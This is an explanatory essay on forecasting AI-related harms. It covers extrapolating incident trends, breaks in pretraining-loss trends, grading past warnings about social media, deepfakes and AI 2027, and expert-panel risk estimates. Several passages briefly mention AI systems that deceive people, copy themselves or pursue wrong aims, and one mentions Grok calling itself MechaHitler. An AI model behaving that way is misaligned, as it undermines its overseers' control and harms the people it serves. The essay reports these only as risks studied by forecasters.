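This method can cover abilities that no AI has yet, but its answer depends on assumptions that nobody can backtest. For example, lowering the upper limit from 10⁴⁵ to 10⁴⁰ would raise the estimate from 20% to 30%.

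A forecaster can build a more modest causal model of harm by separately projecting exposure, harm per exposure and the share of harms that are recorded, then multiplying them. ChatGPT's weekly users almost tripled during 2025, and three more years at that rate would bring them above the world's population. Exposure therefore needs a curve that levels off, even if the incident count has looked exponential so far. The hackathon team acknowledged that the incident rate should level off once everyone who wants AI is using it, but left this out of its model.

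Projecting each quantity separately also shows which assumption most affects the result. In the estimate of chatbot conversations about self-harm, the yearly totals were rising, but the falling share of bad responses pointed to less harm in 2026. However, errors multiply. If each of three quantities is uncertain by a factor of 2, and the errors are independent, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 3.3. A simple curve may well predict next year's incident count more accurately, but for 2030 it matters more whether the number of users can keep growing.

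### When a trend changes slope

Extrapolation assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue. *Pretraining loss*, a closely watched measure of AI progress, broke its trend in 2026. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its developer trains it further to solve problems and follow instructions, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported this loss for the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code.

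In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the data for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

OpenAI expects important new abilities to appear when loss reaches about 0.70. Its models began producing major mathematical results at 0.76. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the later one. A forecaster who extended the earlier line in January 2026 would have been badly wrong, and no backtest on the years before the break could have revealed the error.

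Whether the faster fall continues depends on what caused it. OpenAI credits mostly long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent AI automating the work. In the LessWrong forum thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining for two years and then applied all the delayed improvements at once. If so, the steep line shows the company catching up, and it should flatten when the backlog runs out. If AI is increasingly designing its successors, the line could get even steeper. The data points fit both of these explanations, and they also fit a third. According to the newsletter post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss.

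The break falls in a different year when a different series is used. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, points out that pretraining loss leaves out gains from later training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had almost identical losses, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a broad index of abilities. The loss alone would have shown hardly any progress between them.

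It's also hard to recognise a break in a trend while it is happening. METR's best-known chart tracks the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, compares METR's original estimate, that this length doubles every seven months, with an estimate of three and a half months based only on newer models. Over two years, the length would grow 11-fold at the first rate and more than 100-fold at the second. In early 2026 a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 12 hours, twice the previous record. But Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for that figure ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration could have been noise.

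AI may improve faster on tests than in ordinary use, which is a further problem for forecasts of harm. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could reliably complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. If AI's usefulness to criminals lags behind test results in the same way, a projection of fraud based on those results would be too high.

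When the trend in a total changes, it helps to examine its parts separately. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, argues that progress in the best AI models seemed to speed up twice, in 2024 and late 2025, but that each leading company sped up only once, first OpenAI and then Anthropic. Extending a line through both changes would assume a repeated acceleration that neither company had shown. Similarly, investment scams alone could cause a sharp acceleration in total fraud losses. A forecaster who fitted one curve to the total would then project that acceleration onto frauds that have barely grown, such as business email compromise.

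## How have earlier warnings fared?

Warnings published years ago avoid leakage, the flaw in backtests where knowledge of the outcome influences the forecast. But the people who choose which warnings to grade already know the outcomes, and their choices can distort the record just as badly.

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, by James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of mistaken panics. It lists only warnings that Lewis considers failures, including a 1964 article announcing an age of famine, claims from the early 1970s that the Earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and peak oil. Lewis also counts as a failure a pundit's 2019 remark that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people in a short time, because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. But 7 million is the number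 of deaths that countries reported, and the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. Anyone who mainly wanted to know whether a terrible pandemic was coming would also call the remark a success.

Forecasters can avoid this *selection bias* by grading everything they predicted. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Citing only the hits or only the misses would misrepresent that record. Few people who warn about harm keep such a record, so the next best option is to ask the same questions of well-known warnings that proved right and ones that proved wrong: what the author said, how precisely, what happened, and whether the cause the author named was at work.

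### Social media as a precedent

Harris's warnings about social media are old enough to check against later data. Nusca (2018), in *It's Time for Tech Companies to Build More Humane Products*, quotes Harris telling a health conference that technology was "going to demand more attention, not less". The claim included no number or date. For social media, it held for about four years. In a 2025 analysis for the Financial Times, the research company GWI found that time spent on social media peaked in 2022 and had fallen by almost 10% by the end of 2024, though it kept rising in North America. Harris, who had also mentioned Netflix, could reply that "technology" includes streaming and chatbots, so the claim is too vague to tell whether the fall refutes it.

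Harris did make one numerical forecast with a date in the 2019 talk, saying that about 4 billion more people would come online in the next six years. According to the United Nations' telecommunications agency, about 4.1 billion people were online in 2019, so the forecast would have required almost everyone alive to be online by 2025. The agency's figure for 2025 was about 6 billion, which means the increase was about half what Harris expected.

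Harris also predicted that computer-generated faces would say whatever words each listener found most trustworthy. AI companions can now do something like this. But tailoring added little in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so this way of exploiting people seems weaker than Harris feared, at least in politics.

Harris's most serious claim was that social media had caused a rise in depressive symptoms among teenage girls. He showed a graph, based on the work of the psychologist Jean Twenge, in which these symptoms climbed steeply after about 2013. The rise continued after the talk. In surveys by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the share of high-school girls who felt persistently sad or hopeless rose from 36% in 2011 to 47% in 2019 and 57% in 2021, then fell to 53% in 2023.

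Researchers still disagree about the cause. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are largely responsible. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in a review of the book in *Nature* that most studies find small or mixed associations, and that teenagers who are already unhappy may use social media more. A committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

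Some of the best causal evidence comes from Facebook's gradual opening to US colleges between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used difference in differences to compare colleges that had Facebook with colleges still waiting for it. Students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived, apparently because they compared themselves unfavourably with others. This fits Harris's complaint about teenagers looking at hundreds of photos of friends having fun without them. It gives less support to the claim that AI was the cause, since Facebook had no news feed for most of that period. The study also can't show how much of the later rise in mental health problems among younger girls was due to social media.

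### Malicious AI and scarce metals

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 others, covered roughly the next five years. The authors expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and more common, enable new kinds, and make attacks better targeted and harder to trace. They gave examples but did not estimate rates.

The expectations about deception in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) have held up well. Criminals used what appeared to be a cloned voice to steal about $240,000 from a British energy company in 2019, and the $25 million theft from Arup followed in 2024. But ChatGPT came out only three months before the report's five-year horizon ended, so most of the growth in AI-enabled deception came later. The physical attacks it described, such as a cleaning robot carrying a bomb into a finance ministry, have had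 few parallels outside war. The report identified kinds of crime to prepare for but did not show how much of each to expect.

Warnings about natural resources have a longer record. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution to project what would happen under different assumptions. If growth continued unchanged, the most likely result was a sudden decline in population and industry within a hundred years. These were conditional projections, but critics often treat the book as a failed forecast of collapse by 2000.

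Later comparisons with real data have been more favourable to the model. Turner (2008) found that the first 30 years followed its "standard run", which ends in collapse. Herrington (2021) found that newer data fitted two scenarios best, one ending in collapse and the other in a milder decline because technology improves quickly. The scenarios had barely diverged by then, so the good fit is little evidence that collapse will follow.

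In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who shared the worry about scarcity, and two colleagues bet the economist Julian Simon that $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten would cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet the inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

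Simon won the bet, but he was partly lucky in its dates. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) found that Ehrlich would have won over most ten-year periods since 1900. The price of tin fell partly because an international cartel collapsed in 1985, which had little to do with either man's theory. The bet turned a claim about a trend into a forecast anyone could check, but the result of one decade was weak evidence about whether population growth makes resources scarce.

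### Deepfakes and elections

Many experts expected AI to disrupt the 2024 elections. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) describes warnings that deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud could flood voters in what was supposed to be the first "AI election". In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation the world's most severe short-term risk. These warnings had a date, but most gave no probability and didn't define what would count as swinging an election.

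In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan examined every case the magazine WIRED collected from elections worldwide in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. For example, a candidate with laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. One supposed deepfake actually showed a hired actor.

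They also cite a News Literacy Project count of misinformation about the US election, in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, were seven times as common as AI-generated content. They argue that the supply of misinformation was never the limiting factor. People mostly seek out and believe misinformation that suits views they already hold, so extra fakes compete for the same audience.

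Counts of election deepfakes vary widely between studies. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites a count of 215 cases of deepfake disinformation across 50 countries' elections in 2024. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, collected 231 deepfakes around the US presidential election alone. The second study counted individual images, videos and audio clips, whether or not they were disinformation, which probably explains the difference. Neither count measures how many votes changed. Nobody has shown that a deepfake decided an election in 2024, and the evidence makes a large effect unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

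Kapoor and Narayanan also doubted that better technology would make AI disinformation more effective later. The US midterm elections of November 2026 tested this view. In December 2025, WPSU's *Voters to face unprecedented levels of AI-generated misinformation in 2026* reported that campaigns would probably use far more realistic AI images of their opponents. This trend forecast came true. Spending on AI-generated political ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million in 2026, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*.

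By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks US political advertising, had found 164 ads that used AI, up from 33 in May (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Of the 164, 69% had no label disclosing the use of AI. The project finds these ads partly through news reports and disclaimers, so it misses some, and the rise may partly reflect closer attention.

In March, The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reported that strategists and experts thought AI-generated political ads were working. After the vote, strategists quoted in KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) thought the ads had had little effect on voters, partly because many were absurd. One showed a group of Democrats hiding in a Trojan horse.

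Neither judgement is based on a measured effect. Over 90% of the spending supported Republicans, and many of them lost. But polls had predicted a Democratic landslide, and the same candidates might have lost by more without the ads. Campaigns could measure the effect by showing an ad only in randomly chosen districts. Until someone does that, the midterms are good evidence that AI ads don't easily overturn a large lead, but we can't infer much from them about close races.

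One expert told CNA that the greater threat is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results can't measure. That may be true, and Kapoor and Narayanan also worried in 2024 that politicians could dismiss real recordings as fakes. But a loss of trust would not prove right the people who predicted that AI would swing an election, unless they predicted that loss too.

### What scenario writers got right

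In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of 2022 to 2026. It predicts both what AI would be able to do and what harm it would cause, so readers can compare how the two kinds of prediction fared when the same person made them at the same time.

The claims about abilities were mostly accurate. Kokotajlo expected chatbots to attract huge investment, models to write notes to themselves before answering, developers to combine models into larger systems, and useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026. He got some details wrong, expecting developers to build assistants by training models to play the board game Diplomacy and the chip shortage to ease in 2024.

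The story was much less accurate about harm. In it, AI-driven propaganda was spreading through most online political discussion by 2024, and by 2026 the internet had split into territories belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, each with its own censorship. In an interview for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo said he had "basically missed" on propaganda.

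The story had called these effects "natural extensions of trends that had been ongoing for years". One of those trends was that technology companies seemed to be increasingly moderating political discussion in the left's favour. Kokotajlo now thinks that they stopped because it became unfashionable, and that some switched sides. Popper's advice to look for the conditions behind a trend would have helped here. But Kokotajlo also thinks AI propaganda may be as widespread as he predicted without anyone having noticed, since the people who run fake accounts don't publish their results. One reader commented that the prediction had come true in the form of flattering chatbots and recommendation systems, but almost any warning could be graded as correct if graders allowed that kind of substitution.

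Kokotajlo was also the lead author of AI 2027. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the scenario had scores on a well-known programming test rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted.

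Later in the year, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The update dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. There may be good reasons to focus on current measures, but leaving out one of the worst misses raises the average, so the increase doesn't show that reality is catching up with the scenario. The update also reports failed predictions about politics and public opinion. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and a survey showed no rise in how important the public considered AI.

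Outsiders have been fairly impressed too. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch found the scenario far-fetched in 2025, but a year later one of them wrote that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close".

AI 2027 made few claims about actual harm in 2025. It said that AI would be good at hacking and could help terrorists design biological weapons. The AI Futures Project considers these claims roughly on track, but they are about dangerous abilities, not attacks. The clearest claim about incidents was that models in ordinary use would no longer misbehave as badly as they had in 2023 and 2024. Grok later called itself MechaHitler, which the authors consider a potential counterexample. However, their prediction excluded behaviour that users had prompted, and Grok's was partly prompted.

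### When a warning prevents the harm

A *self-defeating forecast* is one that leads people to prevent what it predicted. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the worst of the predicted damage never happened. Counting this as a false alarm would be a mistake. But anyone whose prediction fails can claim that their warning prevented the harm, so that claim needs evidence.

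The evidence on ozone is excellent because each step in the explanation could be measured. Governments acted before the worst damage, the concentration of ozone-depleting gases in the air then fell, and the ozone layer began to recover.

The warning about the "millennium bug" is harder to judge. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, and experts feared widespread failures on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries that had prepared much less also had few problems. If the danger had been as great as experts feared, those countries should have had widespread failures.

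We can put rough numbers on this reasoning. Suppose that the warning implied a 60% chance of serious trouble in any unprepared country. Three such countries would then all escape with a probability of

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064,

or about 6%. If the warning was mistaken, they would almost certainly all escape. Three quiet countries would therefore shift the odds about 16 to 1 towards error. The shift would be smaller if the countries weren't independent, for example because they all used software that American companies had already repaired.

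There is some evidence that warnings about deepfakes prevented a disaster in 2024. PolitiFact mentions a study which found that campaigns avoided generative AI because they feared a backlash from the media and the public. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers and political consultants made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, to limit legal and reputational risks. Years of alarm probably contributed to those risks.

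By 2026 several of these restraints had weakened. The US government had scaled back its election protection teams, social media companies had cut safety staff, and campaigns were much less reluctant to use AI. If restraint had been the main thing preventing AI from swinging an election, there should have been clearer signs of trouble in 2026. The lack of such signs suggests the warnings were wrong, but it is not conclusive, because AI companies had set up their own election teams and the result wasn't close. Only about 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign ads, so a better test would compare close races in states with and without such laws.

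### False alarms

Critics who accuse people of raising false alarms about AI can cite past warnings about misinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 partly because people might use it to generate misinformation, and that news outlets expected a flood of misinformation when Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023. Neither model led to the mass persuasion that people feared. As early as 1912, members of Congress proposed a law against retouching photographs without the subject's consent.

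The more a new warning has in common with past ones, the more their failure should count against it. Ehrlich's lost bet is not evidence about chatbots. But the fears about GPT-2, LLaMA and the 2024 elections all assumed that cheaper fakes would deceive more voters, so each failed warning makes that assumption less plausible. These failures don't count against warnings about fraud, where one successful lie can cover the cost of thousands of unsuccessful ones.

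The usual reply to the charge is that caution leads to false alarms. If a flood would cost 20 times as much as an evacuation, it makes sense to evacuate whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%. At exactly 5%, 19 out of 20 evacuations will turn out to have been unnecessary, even though each was a reasonable decision. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 could be defended in the same way, since a precaution can be reasonable even when disaster is unlikely.

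This defence works only for people who said in advance that the chance was small, because anyone who gave no probability can claim afterwards to have meant 5%. If twenty independent warnings each give a 5% chance, and those estimates are right, there is about a 36% chance that none of the predicted events happens (0.95²⁰). At 50% each, that chance falls to about one in a million.

False alarms can also do harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that alarmist talk about AI and elections could itself reduce trust in democracy. In a survey cited by KPBS, about 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms. If trust in elections falls, researchers will have to work out how much of the decline is due to deepfakes and how much to warnings about them.

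### Do trend claims do better?

Trend claims look more successful in the cases graded here, but they were also easier to satisfy:

| Warning | Kind | Precision | Outcome | Was the stated cause at work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris on attention, 2018 | Trend claim | Direction only | Right for social media until 2022 | Probably |
| Harris on teenage girls, 2019 | Trend claim | Direction only | Right until 2021 | Disputed |
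| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2018 | Trend claim | Direction, over about five years | Right on deception, mostly later | Yes, to an unknown extent |
| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972 | Projection | Curves to 2100 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Ehrlich on metal prices, 1980 | Event forecast | Exact prices and date | Wrong | Other causes outweighed it |
| Deepfakes swinging elections, 2024 | Event warning | Date, but no threshold | No known case | Deepfakes existed; no measured effect on votes |
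| *What 2026 looks like* on propaganda, 2021 | Dated scenario | Years, but few numbers | Mostly wrong | Unclear |
| AI 2027 on abilities in 2025 | Dated scenario | Many numbers | Mostly right, but too fast | Yes |

A lenient grader might pass three of the first four warnings and one of the last four. If both groups were equally reliable and four of the eight warnings passed, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the first group's favour about 24% of the time. A strict grader who also wanted clear evidence of the cause might pass only one in each group, leaving no gap. These warnings are also famous, and people may remember them because they succeeded or failed so visibly.

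Comparing predictions about abilities with predictions about harm is a little more informative, because *What 2026 looks like* contains both. Kokotajlo predicted the technology's abilities more accurately than what companies, governments and voters would do with it. The deepfake warnings were wrong in a similar way, since the fakes appeared but apparently did not deceive most people. In *AI 2027 Tracker*, by contrast, a forum user who has followed 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario reports a pattern of "risks before capabilities", though a risk can appear early without yet having hurt anyone.

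A proper comparison would need far more cases. If trend claims came true 75% of the time and event forecasts 50%, researchers would need about 60 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to collect the warnings when people made them, before anyone knew which would become famous.

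## What do expert panels forecast, and how far can their numbers be trusted?

Expert panels record every forecast before anyone knows the outcome, so readers can later judge a panel on all its forecasts rather than only a few famous hits or misses. Panels can also estimate harms that have never happened, for which there is no trend to extrapolate. But their numbers are still opinions and depend heavily on who answers and how the organisers word the question.

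### How a panel arrives at a number

*Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from specialists. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compares several such procedures for use in health care.

In a *Delphi* study, experts answer alone, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and may then change their own. This repeats for several rounds. Answers usually move closer together, either because experts learn from one another or because outliers give in, and readers can't tell which from the final figures.

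The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion among the experts. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain each step in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Experts investigate the question and each make a private estimate. They then discuss their differences with a facilitator, who tries to clear up misunderstandings and bring out evidence but doesn't push for agreement. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

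For a quantity such as next year's fraud losses, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the two limits. Experts give the limits first because people who start with a best guess tend to set the limits too close to it.

*Cooke's classical method* checks how well calibrated the experts are. Experts answer *seed questions*, to which the organisers already know the answers, and those who do well count for more in the final result. In its usual form, each expert's weight is proportional to

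statistical accuracy × informativeness,

and anyone whose accuracy falls below a minimum gets no weight. Accuracy means that the true values fall inside the expert's ranges about as often as they should. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, so there is little credit for saying "between 0% and 100%". Soares and colleagues describe a study of antibiotic resistance in which the ten seed questions asked about the same resistance rates in earlier years.

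None of the AI studies below weights its experts in this way. A fraud study could fairly easily ask experts about past losses from types of crime whose figures they are unlikely to know by heart, but there are no comparable past cases to ask about for a catastrophe that kills a million people.

### The MIT Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study that a team including MIT researchers ran from September to November 2025. The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. It covered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths,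 more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but take no further precautions specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The average probabilities of catastrophe for four of the highest-rated risks were:

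| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive people, hack, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from criminals, an AI with the wrong aims or an accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack others. A biological weapon designed with AI could belong to both categories.

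Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, it still gave all 24 at least a 5% chance. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high combined risk from these results. They didn't ask the experts for a joint probability. Treating 18 risks as independent, each with exactly a 10% chance, would give a 1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but the catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, so a single disaster could count under several of them.

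Both columns are projections, because each assumes something about what governments and companies will do. The second column is also rather vague, because Saeri and colleagues described "pragmatic mitigations" only briefly, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is less informative about human weaknesses. "Overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence on AI, came 20th for severity. But it came eighth when all the experts, whatever their field, chose the three risks that concerned them most. Specialists may worry less about overreliance than other people do. The severity scale may also contribute to the gap, because it's easier to imagine a cyberattack costing $100 billion than to decide whether making a billion people slightly lonelier would be a catastrophe.

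### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that answers new questions about AI every month or so. Its *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people from industry and think-tank researchers.

In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Assuming such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031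 and a 50% chance by 2035.

The panel also forecast the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert's figures depend on how fast AI improves by 2030:

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

AI remains a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses in the rapid scenario would reach at least $93 billion by 2031.

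The panel answered both kinds of question, one about a defined event and one about the path of a quantity. Neither answer can replace the other, because a cyberattack that did $100 billion in damage might barely change the FBI's total, which normally excludes lost business and repair costs.

Even in a world where AI outperforms the best humans, the median expert expects cybercrime losses to grow more slowly in percentage terms than they have recently. Reported losses grew by 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. Reaching the forecast of $46 billion in 2031 would take average growth of about 14% a year, and reaching $70 billion would take about 22%. Both forecasts also lie between the 2031 values from the two trends fitted earlier to the FBI's data, which are about $37 billion for the straight line and $115 billion for the exponential curve.

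Faster AI progress is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the scenarios. The two forecasts for 2026 differ by $6 billion, although the year was nearly half over when the experts answered. AI could hardly improve enough in the remaining months to make that much difference. Experts may have taken rapid progress as a sign that AI was already helping criminals more than they had thought, or they may have just raised every figure in the column. Some of the $24 billion gap in 2031 may have the same cause. The FBI's total for 2026 will provide an early check, since $31 billion would be a 48% rise in one year. But at most one scenario will come true, so the forecasts for at least one can't be fairly tested.

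### Why the two studies disagree

Multiplying the panel's medians gives a rough probability for a major AI-driven event by 2031:

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.155,

or about 15%. For superforecasters, it is about 17%. Yet the experts in the MIT study gave 21.5% to a catastrophe by September 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone. Their threshold for deaths was a million, while the panel's was 50. Any single event that met the higher threshold would also meet the lower one, so we would expect the panel's probability to be the larger of the two.

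The thresholds differ in other ways, so the panel's is only mostly easier to meet. The panel's question requires an event, but the MIT scale can also count intangible harm and losses that build up gradually. One participant, quoted in PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, pointed out that if AI cost 200 graphic designers a year's income of $50,000 each, the damage would exceed $1 million, the minimum for "substantial" harm. By the same arithmetic, two million such workers would lose $100 billion, enough to count as a catastrophe without any single event. Counting gradual losses could easily affect the figure for unemployment, though probably not the one for dangerous capabilities.

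The MIT scale also had a gap between "severe" financial losses, which ended at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which began at $100 billion. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to round up or down. The researchers first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some AI risks already cost more than that each year.

The MIT study reports means and the panel reports medians, which can differ widely. If five experts give a catastrophe probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%, the median is 10% but the mean is 21.4%, because the two highest estimates pull it up. Saeri and colleagues say that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is, so their medians may well be much lower than their means. They have published the data, so anyone can check this.

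The researchers recruited some experts by invitation and others through referrals, professional networks and a public form where people could nominate themselves. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 20% completed the survey. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to volunteer for a long survey about its dangers. The experts also rated only risks within their own expertise, and between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Someone who has chosen to study AI-enabled weapons may take them more seriously than most.

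A panel's average forecast can depend more on who is recruited than on what the experts discuss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A panel with equal numbers from each group would average about 10%. If only one in ten members came from the concerned group, the average would be about 2%, with each group's forecast unchanged.

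Even careful organisers can have problems with question wording. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post, points out that the institute first presented one of the panel's answers as the probability of rapid AI progress. The question had asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance may still expect almost nobody to choose it, because they think slower progress is more likely. The institute corrected its description. Members of the public are especially sensitive to wording. In a survey connected with the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, their median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers reworded the question.

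Resolution criteria also limit what a forecast covers. In wave 9, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

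The choice of average and the recruitment of worried specialists seem the most likely reasons for the mismatch. The assumption of no new precautions must also explain part of it, since the MIT figure for dangerous capabilities drops to 12% with mitigations. A direct comparison would require asking both groups the same question.

### How accurate have panels been?

The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the results.

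Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given probabilities of 7% to 20% to the scores that AI went on to achieve on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and domain experts had given 21% to 44%. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have underestimated all four results, so the errors are not independent.

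The newer panel may be making the same mistake. In a survey in August and September 2025, its median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Little more than a year later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The experts didn't expect this so soon, although a 60% forecast isn't wrong when the event happens.

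Forecasters in the tournament made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Carbon removal needs physical equipment that takes time to build and pay for, while a language model can improve with the next release. AI-related harm depends partly on software and partly on how institutions and criminals behave, so it's unclear whether forecasts of it are more likely to be too low or too high. The AI questions settled so far were about progress rather than harm.

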